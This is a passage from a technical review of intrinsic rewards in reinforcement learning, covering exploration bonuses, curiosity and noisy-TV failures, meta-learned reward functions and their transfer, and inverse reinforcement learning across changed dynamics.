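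Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a task with 100 levers, only one of which gave a task reward. The potential φ was the number of different levers tried, and γ was 0.9. After the agent has tried 50 levers, a new one gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 and a familiar one gives 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5, so the new lever's shaping reward is 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives −10 and the shaping no longer favours any lever. Agents with this term tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the rewarding one. Agents given a reward for varied behaviour, which never ran out, kept switching between the rewarding lever and others.

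They list count-based rewards as natural members of this class, but the plain β/√n bonus does not qualify, because its total over n visits to a single state–action pair is about 2β√n, which grows without limit. The bonus for each visit does shrink to zero, so the formula may still do little harm in the end, but the theorem does not cover it. A designer who wants the guarantee could reward increases in the number of distinct states visited, which is bounded in a finite environment.

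The guarantee also leaves open how long the distortion lasts and whether the addition speeds up learning. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to climb out. Lidayan and colleagues first rewarded distance from the valley floor, and the car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the distance as a classic potential removed that incentive but did not help the car learn, possibly because it lost the reward each time it rolled back. The version that worked used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far. Designing it required enough knowledge of the task to see that distance in either direction was worth recording.

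### Setting the size and the speed of decay

The bonus and the task reward have to be in comparable units, but the units of the task reward are arbitrary. If every payout in the two-arm example is multiplied by 100, the arms score 50.1 and 40.5, and with a β of 1 the agent never tries the second arm again. If the payouts are divided by 100, the difference between the arms is 0.001, and the agent may pull the worse arm up to a million times before it stops. Neither change alters the task or its best behaviour. A designer could rescale rewards automatically, but only after the agent has seen some, and in the tasks that most need exploration it may see none for a long time.

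Some methods shrink the bonus on a fixed schedule, regardless of the agent's experience. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) multiplies its bonus by β_t = β₀(1 − ρ)^t, where t is the training step and ρ is the decay rate. With ρ = 0.001, the weight halves about every 700 steps. Sorg's agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and a bonus on that schedule would have been practically zero by then. A bonus that shrank much more slowly would distract an agent in an easy task.

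*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) observes that the bonuses an agent received when a place was new persist in its Q-value estimates. Lowering the bonus's weight affects only future rewards, so the designer cannot simply switch the agent from exploring to exploiting.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) reports that an exploration bonus helps in Atari games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but distracts the agent in others, such as James Bond, where the task reward alone gives enough guidance. Its method, EIPO, requires the policy trained on both rewards to earn as much task reward as the best policy could. Since nobody knows that maximum in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone as a reference and puts more weight on the task reward when the first policy falls behind. EIPO consistently matched the better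 of training with the bonus and training without it. This is good evidence that a designer can avoid the harm a bonus can do without tuning its weight for each game, though this requires training a second policy and continually comparing the two rather than following a fixed formula.

Ziki (2025), in *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to set the weight instead. At each step, the network takes the agent's action, task reward and curiosity reward as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Ziki evolved the network to maximize the agents' lifetime return in two grid worlds, one where the agent must unlock a door and an empty one where it must reach a goal. In new grid worlds, which combined a key, a door and a goal or asked the agent to pick up an object behind the door, agents using the network finished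 training with higher task returns than the curiosity baselines. This shows that the weighting rule can transfer among small worlds built from the same keys and doors. Ziki claims only that it could save tuning on tasks with similar mechanics.

A recent comparison found less benefit from adding a bonus to the task reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained agents on grid-world puzzles, either with the task reward alone or with an added bonus for novelty within each episode, weighted at 0.001. In the calibration runs, the bonus made no detectable difference on any of the three candidate training tasks. On one of them, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box, the better of the two rewards averaged a success rate of 0.006 over the first million steps. Metoyer then searched for a reward that also gave credit for picking up, dropping and toggling objects.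 The best reward from the search beat both the task reward alone and the task reward with the novelty bonus on a puzzle not used in the search.

Only 4 of 20 agents solved the puzzle, so the success was limited. The result also isn't a clean test of the β/√n formula, because novelty that resets every episode does not fade over training, and Metoyer tried only one weight. But a bonus that treats all new views alike gives no extra credit for picking up a key, which seems to matter more than seeing another stretch of floor when doors are locked.

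### Novelty that teaches nothing

Counting visits requires a rule for when two situations are the same. In a small grid the rule is obvious. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so an agent that counted them would treat nearly every image as new, and its bonus would never fade. If it counted too coarsely, treating every view of a room as one state, the bonus would run out before the agent noticed a key on the table.

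One widely used exploration bonus is based on a pseudo-count. A model predicts what the agent will observe, and the pseudo-count is calculated from how much the model's probability for an observation rises after it occurs once more. The choice of model therefore determines which observations are treated as similar. Another bonus uses prediction error instead of counts, on the grounds that familiar things are easy to predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that errors measured on random features of the image were sufficient for many popular games, but learned features seemed to carry over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

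A well-known weakness of using prediction error as an exploration bonus is that the bonus doesn't shrink when outcomes are random. Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a television whose channel it could change. The agent kept receiving the bonus, because no amount of watching makes random channels predictable. According to Metoyer's summary, learning slowed drastically, although agents sometimes still ended up collecting the task reward. In Lidayan and colleagues' decomposition, the pictures produce prediction error but have no information value.

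Rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error should avoid this, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* takes that approach by monitoring learning progress. Lidayan and colleagues propose a version with a guarantee, which splits curiosity into two potentials. The first is a classic potential equal to a fixed model's prediction error in each state. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions, which someone still has to choose. The agent can't gain from the first potential by staying put, and watching television can't raise the second indefinitely.

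Counting observations doesn't solve the problem either. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose alarm may ring once, after a delay unknown to the agent, or never. At startup the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank from then on. Otherwise, the display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. They prove that with a pseudo-count bonus, every policy that maximises the total bonus over 64 steps or more skips the inspection.

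Seeing one of the four possible observations n times yields a total bonus of about 2√n. Over 10,000 steps, an agent with a blank display sees the same observation almost every time and receives about 200. An agent that keeps pressing one of the display's buttons can see one observation half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, for a total of about 341. Each bonus shrinks as the counts grow, as the candidate formula requires, but the uninformative choice still yields the higher total. Viteri and colleagues study the bonus alone and assume perfect optimisation, so their proof does not rule out that a strong task reward would have kept the agent working on its task.

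They also prove that rewarding the total reduction in uncertainty ranks policies correctly whenever one explores strictly better than another, provided there are finitely many ways the environment might work and the agent's prior gives each a nonzero probability. This bonus fades by itself as the agent runs out of things to learn.

However, the agent's choices depend on how the bonus measures learning. Suppose four coin flips determine how the environment works, and the agent can learn either all four at once or only three, one at a time. If the bonus is the information gained in bits, the first option earns 4 and the second earns 3. If the bonus is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first option earns 1.875 and the second earns 3 (1 per flip), so the agent would choose to learn less. A bonus based on beliefs also requires a list of the ways the environment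 might work, which is easy to write for four coin flips but hard to write for an environment like a kitchen.

### The goal still comes from outside

Even if someone found a bonus with the right size, decay and notion of novelty for every environment, the formula would still contain the task reward, r_ext. In the column of five cells, one designer may want the agent to reach the bottom and another the top. The dynamics are the same, so an agent with the same experience gets the same bonus in both cases, and only the task reward distinguishes the two tasks.

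Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments, and the agents did surprisingly well by the games' own scores. They attribute this to the close alignment between curiosity and the hand-designed rewards of many games. When a game designer puts points where the new scenery is, an agent that seeks novelty also collects points. The result may not extend to places like hospitals and tax offices, which nobody has arranged so that seeking novelty also achieves the goal.

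In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the goal comes from people, whose comparisons are used to train several reward models. The average of these models' outputs is the task reward. The exploration bonus comes from uncertainty in that learned reward and decays during training. The same bonus could be used with many tasks, but each new task needs new comparisons from people.

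A shrinking bonus also does not correct a wrong task reward. As the bonus shrinks, the agent comes closer to maximising the task reward alone. If the reward models score some useless behaviour highly, an agent that explored well is more likely to find that behaviour, and once the bonus is gone it has no incentive to do anything else.

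## What happened when researchers searched for a general-purpose intrinsic reward?

People chose the form of the count bonus by reasoning about what an agent doesn't yet know. Several groups have instead used a search to choose the reward, then tested whether it helps agents in environments not used in the search. Here too, "universal" means general-purpose, in the sense that one intrinsic reward is useful in unfamiliar environments.

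The early searches tested each candidate reward by running an agent for a full lifetime. That was practical for 3,240 short lists of numbers in a 6 × 6 grid, but not for a neural network with thousands of weights. The attempts since 2018 differ mainly in how they avoid this computation and in how different the test settings were from those where the reward was learned.

### Learning a reward during a single task

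Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced trial and error with calculus. Their agent learns by policy gradient, which means that it raises the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers the probability of the others. It trains on r_ext + λr_η(s, a), where r_η is a neural network with weights η. Each update moves the policy's weights from θ to θ′. Since the learned reward enters that update, θ′ depends on η, and the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in the reward on the task return J:

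∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J × ∇_η θ′.

The first factor is how the task return changes with the updated policy, and the second is how the updated policy changes with the reward.

For example, a machine might have two arms, where arm 1 gives a task reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0. The agent pulls arm 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 at first, and its step size is 0.1. After a pull of arm 1, adding 1 to that arm's learned reward would raise the updated parameter θ′ by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The task return rises by about 0.25 per unit of θ, so its gradient with respect to that learned reward is about 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. After a pull of arm 2, the gradient with respect to arm 2's learned reward is about −0.0125. The method therefore raises the learned reward for arm 1 and lowers it for arm 2, without running a separate lifetime for each candidate reward function.

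In all 15 Atari games, agents given the learned reward outscored agents trained on the game score alone, by more than 10% in nine. They also did better in 13 of the games than agents given a constant bonus for staying alive. In five simulated-robot tasks where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, the learned reward helped in four and hurt in the fifth, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well in three of the five tasks as agents trained on both rewards, so the reward network had learned much of the task reward.

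The Atari comparison somewhat favors the method, because for each game the researchers plotted the best of the settings they tried for the reward network, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. More importantly for generality, they trained the reward and the policy together on one task and did not give the finished reward to a new agent.

### A reward that remembers the agent's whole life

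The 2020 study by Zheng and colleagues, whose transfer tests are described earlier in this report, made the reward network recurrent, so it kept a running summary of everything since the start of the agent's life. The study also changed the network's objective from the return of the current episode to lifetime return. Each new agent trained only on the network's output, so the task reward could influence the agent only through the network.

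The gradient is

∇_η J = E[G_t × ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) × ∇_η θ_t],

where G_t is the task reward from step t to the end of the life, π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, and θ_t is the policy's weights at that step. Those weights depend on every reward the agent has received so far, and tracing that dependence through thousands of updates is infeasible. The researchers cut it off after five updates and trained a second network to estimate how much task reward the rest of the life would bring. They ran 64 lives in parallel, each with a random starting policy and a newly sampled task, and updated the reward network 200,000 times.

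The world with three objects shows why the lifetime objective matters. In each life, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A life had 50 episodes, and touching an object ended the episode. A is worth 0 on average and C 0.25, so an agent that maximized only the current episode's expected reward would always go to C and collect about 12.5 over its life. An agent that tries A once, then C once, and then keeps to the better of the two expects less reward in the first episode. But the better object is worth 0.396 on average, so this agent collects about 19 over its life.

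Agents trained with the learned reward came close to this strategy. In one life, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The network first rewarded going to A, then C, and from the third episode A again. If the agent happened to visit C first, the network rewarded going to A next. It penalised B throughout. Unlike the policy, the reward network could carry information from one episode to the next.

The researchers trained other reward networks for three more worlds:

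- In a set of four rooms with a hidden goal, the network rewarded unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then rewarded going straight back to it. A count bonus and a prediction-error bonus both kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal.
- In a room where the agent needed a key to open any of three boxes, agents trained on the task reward did not learn to open a box. With the learned reward, their exploration was near-optimal, although the world has more than 3 billion states.
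- In a world where the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the network began to penalise the current favourite a few episodes before the swap. This made the agent's choices less settled, and it adapted faster.

Only the first of these resembles a fading exploration bonus, and even there the bonus stopped when the agent found the goal, because the network had learned there was only one. A bonus that can only shrink could not have prepared an agent for the swaps. A network without memory, which received only the current step as input, did much worse.

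Each of the four worlds had its own reward network, so this knowledge was specific to each world. The transfer tests all took place in the world with three objects. The new learner was Q-learning, whereas that world's reward network had trained only with actor-critic agents, which adjust a policy directly using a learned estimate of returns. That is a real change of learner, but the room, the objects and the range of their values stayed the same.

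When nothing changed, RL² had an advantage mostly early in training, because its policy could already move around the grid. Agents with the learned reward eventually performed about as well as RL² and better than MAML, but it is better to transfer a policy when the new agent has the same controls and little time to learn.

### Searching over programs

A network trained on pictures of a small room can't accept a robot's joint angles as input. *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by searching over short programs instead of network weights. The programs' building blocks include neural networks that learn while the program runs, memory buffers and measures of distance. Each block has a type, such as "state" or "action", and its form depends on the environment. For example, the program builds an image-processing network if the state is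 an image, and an ordinary network if it is a list of joint angles. Each new agent starts with untrained networks, so only the program transfers.

The researchers split the problem between two programs. One calculates an intrinsic reward i from the agent's experience, and the other, the reward combiner, mixes i with the task reward r.

For the first part, the researchers used a room that the agent sees as an image, with no task reward. They scored each program by the number of different cells the agent visited in 2,500 steps. Programs could have at most seven operations. About 52,000 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and programs that could minimise their training losses while ignoring the data. A simple predictor estimated each program's score from its operations, so the search could try promising programs first. The search ran about half of the programs and used 13 days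 of GPU time.

The best program, which the researchers named FAST, has only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state that followed. The reward is the difference between the network's prediction for the current state and its prediction for the next one. Of the best 16 programs, 13 were variants of FAST, and the other three used a more complicated idea that the researchers struggled to interpret. They didn't know of anyone who had proposed either idea before.

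The combiner came from a separate search on lunar lander, a task in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The best of 2,500 candidates was

r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i),

where t is the current step and T the length of the agent's life. When i is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the formula is roughly

r̂ ≈ i² + (1 − t/T)i + (t/T)r.

For an intrinsic reward of 0.1, the full formula gives:

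| Point in the agent's life | Training reward if r = 0 | Training reward if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Halfway | 0.055 | 0.509 |
| End | 0.009 | 0.918 |

The agent starts by pursuing only the intrinsic reward and ends by pursuing almost only the task reward. This is the closest any of these searches came to a task reward plus a shrinking bonus, but the count bonus leaves the task reward at full strength from the first step. Here the task reward starts at zero, so an agent that stumbles on the goal early gets no credit for it. The weights also depend on elapsed time instead of the agent's experience, so somebody must know in advance how long the agent will be learning. A search on one task, with a limit of five operations, is also weak evidence for a general law.

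To test transfer, Alet and colleagues took the 2,000 best programs from the room and ran them on lunar lander and on acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. More than 90% of the programs that had done clearly well in the room also did well on both. The researchers then tried the best 16 on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, which have continuous controls and lives of 500,000 steps. The table gives the range of one standard deviation around each group's mean reward per episode:

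| Source of intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants and random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published curiosity methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

This is the widest transfer of an intrinsic reward among these attempts. The room and the robots share neither states nor actions, and nobody adjusted the programs between them. But the published human-designed methods transferred at least as well, so the search matched what people had invented without discovering a better class of reward.

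Ziki points out a problem with the weakest comparison in that table. Every agent received its reward through the combiner, including those with a constant intrinsic reward of zero. For them the formula reduces to r̂ = (t/T)r, which nearly removes the task reward early in life. The robot experiments had no agents trained on the unmodified task reward, so they show that the programs beat noise, but not how much they would add to an ordinary agent's lifetime return. Ziki also objects that the discovered rewards don't shrink as the agent learns, so they fade only because the combiner reduces their weight over time.

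### Treating the reward as a second agent

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) returned to neural networks, but without using the chain rule to differentiate through the agent's updates. The reward network is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Its actions are the rewards given to the agent it trains, and its own return depends on how well that agent does at the task. Both agents learn by PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Training the reward network doesn't require information about how its rewards change the other agent's policy, so the method works with any learner and avoids compute-intensive second-order gradients, but the training signal is noisier.

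The researchers tested the reward on MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each new policy started from random weights and had 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn. During the search, the researchers trained the reward network using a hand-designed measure of progress. At test time, the only task information the network received was whether the arm had succeeded.

In each of three experiments, the task stayed the same (reaching a point, closing a door or pressing a button) but its position varied. Agents trained with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on the hand-designed measure or on the success signal alone, which led to little or no progress. They performed as well on 50 new positions as on the 50 used in the search.

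In the fourth experiment, the researchers trained one reward network on ten types of task and tested it on five others. The policies still improved on the new types, but their success rates were considerably lower than on the training types. The new types were not very different from the old ones. For example, training included opening a door and closing a drawer, and the test included closing a door and opening a drawer. The arm, its controls and the format of its observations were the same throughout.

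A reward may be the wrong thing to learn, so Pappalardo and colleagues also trained a network to output an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than expected. This network did slightly better overall but had the same trouble with new types of task. Ten types of task may also be too few to learn from, and the study trained each network only three times.

### Evolving the weight on curiosity

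Ziki's weighting network, described earlier, leaves the hand-designed curiosity reward unchanged and learns only how much weight to give it. The thesis also tests whether a fixed weight would have been enough. The best fixed weight was 0.001 in the environment where the agent unlocks a door and 0.01 in the empty room. Agents in the door environment did significantly worse with the empty room's weight than with no curiosity reward. Using the door environment's weight in the empty room reduced performance only slightly. A fixed weight can therefore transfer, but a designer would not know beforehand which environment to tune it in.

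To train the network, Ziki used an evolution strategy. It picks a random direction ε and makes two copies of the network, one with its weights shifted by +σε and the other by −σε. Each copy guides a new agent through a complete life on the same task. The copy whose agent earns more task reward scores 1 and the other scores 0. After N such pairs, the weights move in the direction

ĝ = (1/2Nσ) × Σ_i ε_i (F_i⁺ − F_i⁻),

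where F_i⁺ and F_i⁻ are the scores of the two copies in pair i. Scoring each pair by rank stops tasks with large returns from dominating. The method also uses the true lifetime return, whereas the 2020 reward network had to rely on an estimate after five updates.

The maximum return in these worlds is close to 1. Agents with the evolved weighting reached an average final return of 0.533 across four sizes of the world with a key, a door and a goal. In the world where the agent must pick up an object behind a locked door, they reached 0.284, about a hundred times the return of agents with a fixed weight, even one tuned for that world. The fixed-weight agents did not significantly outperform agents without curiosity on either test, though Ziki suspects that they might have with more than 5 million steps.

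When Ziki removed the agent's actions from the network's inputs, the two scores fell to 0.012 and 0.000. Ziki's explanation is that the network uses the sequence of actions to identify which kind of task the agent is doing. In the smallest world, one agent's weight for curiosity grew to about 0.08 at the door and stayed below about 0.03 on open floor, although the network never received the agent's position. This pattern did not appear consistently in larger worlds.

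The dependence on actions also limits transfer. The network requires the same six actions in every environment, so it could not guide an agent with different controls. The 2020 reward network, by contrast, worked with new controls but not with objects absent from its training.

### Four drives and a reset button

Metoyer's 2026 search, introduced earlier for its comparison with a novelty bonus, includes the clearest test of transfer. Metoyer published the search protocol and every planned test on October 28, before any search results existed, which ruled out choosing a favourable test afterwards.

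The candidate rewards imitate bodily needs. There are four, one for each of four events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. Each need h_k lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. It grows at its own refill rate and falls when its event occurs. The reward is the reduction in a total drive V:

r_int = V(h) − V(h′), with V(h) = Σ_k w_k h_k².

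Here h is the set of needs before the step and h′ is the set after it. A candidate consists of twelve numbers: a weight, a refill rate and an amount of relief for each event. Because each reward is a difference, the rewards mostly cancel over an episode, as they do in potential shaping. If all the weights are positive, the total can't exceed the starting value of V, however long the agent keeps picking up and putting down objects.

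An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidate rewards on two training puzzles. In one puzzle the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal; in the other it must unlock a door and pick up a box. The best reward from the evolutionary search weights new views at 0.554, pickups at 0.632, drops at 0.966 and toggles at 0.406. The first pickup in an episode empties the need for pickups, so it earns 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. Later pickups earn nothing because that need never refills. Drops and toggles work the same way, and only the need for new views refills.

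The held-out puzzle, KeyCorridorS3R2, has several rooms. The agent must open the room that contains a key, use the key on a locked door and pick up an object behind it. Each score in the table is the area under the training curve, which here is the average success rate over 2 million training steps, and is the mean of 20 runs.

| Training reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | Key, door and goal | Unlock and pick up |
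|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| With novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| With best reward from random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| With best reward from evolutionary search | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| With hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On the new puzzle, the searched reward beat the task reward and the novelty bonus by far more than chance would explain. It also beat the reward from random search, but the planned tests found no advantage over that reward on either training puzzle. Metoyer suggests that random search did well because only four choices matter: rewarding pickups and toggles, and keeping both of those needs from refilling. About one random candidate in 16 would get all four right.

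The hand-designed reward did even better on the held-out puzzle, solving it in all 20 runs, compared with 4 for the searched reward. Metoyer had chosen the events that mattered in that puzzle, so the hand-designed reward counted only key pickups and the opening of the locked door. The searched reward gives its credit for toggling only once, for the first door the agent opens, which may be the wrong one. This explanation is untested, and the difference could also come from the hand-designed reward's need for opening doors, which kept refilling. On the unlock-and-pick-up puzzle, where the hand-designed reward used generic events, it scored only 0.073. Information about the particular task seems to have helped more than the search.

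Metoyer then changed the first training puzzle so that an action that normally does nothing set all four needs to zero. Taking this action on the first step reduces V from 0.64 to 0, which immediately gives the agent 0.64, the most it can get from this reward in an episode. Metoyer predicted beforehand that learning would collapse. The average success rate fell from 0.829 in new runs where the action did nothing to 0.136 in runs where it reset the needs, below the 0.286 for agents trained on the task reward alone.

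Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so they had not simply learned to press it repeatedly. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. After one press, the needs for pickups, drops and toggles are empty and never refill, so the agent receives no further credit that could guide it to fetch the key or open the door.

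The cap on the total reward gave no protection because the agent could reach it too easily. The search could not have selected against this weakness because it never tested a candidate with the reset action available. Metoyer recommends including environments with such exploits in the selection process, but this helps only with exploits that someone has thought of.

The main limitation of the positive result is that it comes from a single held-out puzzle, built from the same kinds of keys and doors as the training puzzles. All the agents also used the same learning algorithm and settings. It is fair to conclude that a reward for generic events can carry over to a longer puzzle of the same family. It presumably would not help in most environments where there is nothing to pick up or toggle.

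### Why some rewards carried over further

These attempts suggest that a learned reward transfers only to settings where its inputs keep their meaning. The 2020 reward network worked with new controls and a new learner because the same objects appeared in the same room. Metoyer's four events occur in many key-and-door puzzles, but the Ant environment has nothing to toggle. Alet and colleagues' programs transferred to new domains because every environment has states and actions.

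FAST transfers more widely than the 2020 networks but contains none of their knowledge about specific tasks. Those networks had learned that B is never worth touching and that a key comes before a box, so each new agent didn't have to discover this for itself. FAST can run almost anywhere, but it can only encourage an agent to explore, as the published curiosity methods already did.

Learned update rules, which determine how an agent changes its policy in response to rewards, have generalised more widely than the learned reward networks. Metoyer cites two results by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues. In 2020 they discovered a rule on toy environments that also worked on Atari games. In 2025 they discovered another from a population of agents in many environments. It outperformed existing rules on Atari, and it also outperformed several algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it.

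Ziki describes two more examples, in which researchers learned the part of PPO that limits how far each update changes the policy. Lu and colleagues trained their rule only on Ant, and it outperformed ordinary PPO on most of the other simulated robots they tried. Jackson and colleagues added the elapsed fraction of the agent's lifetime as an input, the same t/T used in the reward combiner. They trained their rule on a simplified Space Invaders, and it beat both PPO and Lu and colleagues' rule on every other game and robot in their tests.

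An update rule can use quantities that mean the same thing in every environment, such as the probability of an action before and after an update, so it does not need to recognise a key or a leg. Kirsch and colleagues learned one such rule, which transferred between lunar lander and simulated robots. It does not take the state as input, though, and Alet and colleagues consider that information critical for efficient exploration. This kind of rule also relies entirely on the task reward to define the goal.

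## Can a reward inferred from behaviour be reused where the environment works differently?

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a task's reward from an expert's behaviour when nobody has written one down. Here, "universal" means the inferred reward transfers across dynamics, so it still works when actions have different consequences.

A reward inferred from behaviour in a single environment is not generally guaranteed to work in any other. Observing experts in two sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that works in every environment with the same states and actions, though the proofs rely on strong assumptions about the experts and the data.

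### Two worlds and one expert

An agent stands in front of two rooms, A and B, and must enter one. In world 1, A leads to a third room, G, and B is a dead end. In world 2, A is the dead end and B leads to G. The agent earns a reward of r(A), r(B) or r(G) for entering the corresponding room, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An expert who wants to reach G picks A in world 1 and B in world 2.

Someone who has watched only world 1 might conclude that the expert likes room A. A reward of 1 for entering A and 0 for everything else fits the expert's choice. But in world 2, an agent trained on that reward walks into the dead end. More demonstrations in world 1 would not help, because the expert would pick A every time.

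The choice in world 1 implies only that

r(A) + 0.9r(G) > r(B).

The choice in world 2 adds

r(B) + 0.9r(G) > r(A).

Adding the two inequalities cancels r(A) and r(B), leaving 1.8r(G) > 0. So r(G) must be positive, which rules out the reward for A alone.

Some ambiguity remains, because rewards of 1 for G, 0.85 for A and 0 for B also fit both choices. With these rewards, the route through B to G is worth 0.9, which is more than the 0.85 for A. But suppose that in a third world, B leads to G through an extra, empty room. That route is then worth only 0.81, so an agent with these rewards goes to A and stops there. The expert, who cares only about G, would take the longer route.

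An expert who sometimes picks the worse option reveals more. Suppose the odds of picking one room over the other are e^d, where d is the difference between their returns. If r(G) is 1 and the other rewards are 0, the expert picks the room that leads to G about 71% of the time in both worlds. An observer who knows this rule can convert the frequencies back into returns and gets equations instead of inequalities:

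r(A) + 0.9r(G) − r(B) = 0.9

r(B) + 0.9r(G) − r(A) = 0.9.

Adding the two equations gives r(G) = 1, and subtracting them gives r(A) = r(B). The observer still doesn't know the shared value of r(A) and r(B), but that value can't affect the choice, because the agent always enters exactly one of the two rooms. World 1 alone provides only the first equation, which r(A) = 0.9 and r(G) = 0 also satisfy.

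Most of the theory therefore assumes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation). Such an expert favours better actions but gives every action some probability.

### How the old dynamics get into a reward

The misleading reward in world 1, which gives 0.9 for entering A and nothing for entering G, is a shaped version of the true reward. Let the potential Φ be 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else. Entering A then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving from A to G earns the true reward of 1 minus A's potential of 1, which is 0.

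If the shaping term used the state that actually comes next, it would do no harm in world 2. The agent would earn 0.9 for entering A but lose 1 when the episode ended there, which is worth −0.9 from the start. These cancel, so the agent would pick B. In world 1, however, the loss of 1 for leaving A always coincided with the gain of 1 for reaching G, and the inferred reward records only their total, 0. In world 2, the agent therefore gets 0.9 for entering A without the later loss of 1.

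*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fu, Luo and Levine, gives the general formula for rewards that depend on the state and action:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the next state in the training environment. If the dynamics change, r̂ still contains the old T.

An extreme case is the advantage, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. An agent that maximises it behaves optimally in the training environment, so it is a valid reward there. But it scores every action against the best policy for the old dynamics. In several of Fu and colleagues' experiments, such a reward encouraged agents to copy the expert's old behaviour after the environment had changed.

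### Why one environment gives no guarantee

To infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, an algorithm needs a model of how that behaviour depends on the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common models. The expert may be optimal. It may pick each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the best return available after that action and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Or it may maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness.

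*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out what can be inferred about the reward from unlimited data on each kind of expert. If the environment stays the same, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Any reward that fits an optimal expert under a suitable version of that model has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and any reward that fits either of the other two experts also ranks all policies correctly.

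But these guarantees no longer hold if the dynamics differ in even one state. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that two rewards that both fit the expert perfectly in the old environment can be as far as 1 apart in the new one. The proof allows rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state. It assumes that the expert's behaviour depends only on each action's expected reward, not on how that reward is divided among the possible next states. All three models meet this assumption.

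Their illustration is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right ends up one cell to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three moves work the same way, and the edges wrap around. These two rewards show the problem:

| Actual movement | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
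| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Under both, trying to move left averages −1 and trying to move up or down averages 0, so no expert's behaviour there can distinguish the two rewards. On a dry floor, where every move is straight, an agent maximising Reward 1 goes right and an agent maximising Reward 2 goes left.

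The theorem for a changed discount factor requires only one state where the choice of action affects what happens next. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a finish directly or by a detour through a stop. A designer adds γ₁X to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracts X from the reward for going on to the finish. These changes cancel when the discount factor is γ₁. When it is γ₂, they change the detour's return by (γ₁ − γ₂)X, which the designer can make as large as they like by choosing X. With X = 100 and γ₁ = 0.9, the detour is worth 5 less at γ₂ = 0.95.

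These worst cases rely on strange rewards. If the chance of a diagonal slip were only 1%, Reward 2 would need to give 199 for slipping diagonally right to remain indistinguishable from Reward 1. An algorithm biased towards small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose it. Skalse and Abate similarly argue, informally, that an algorithm could do better than the worst case if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards. Their theorems rule out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, so any guarantee has to restrict the reward or use data from more environments.

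### Restricting the reward to states

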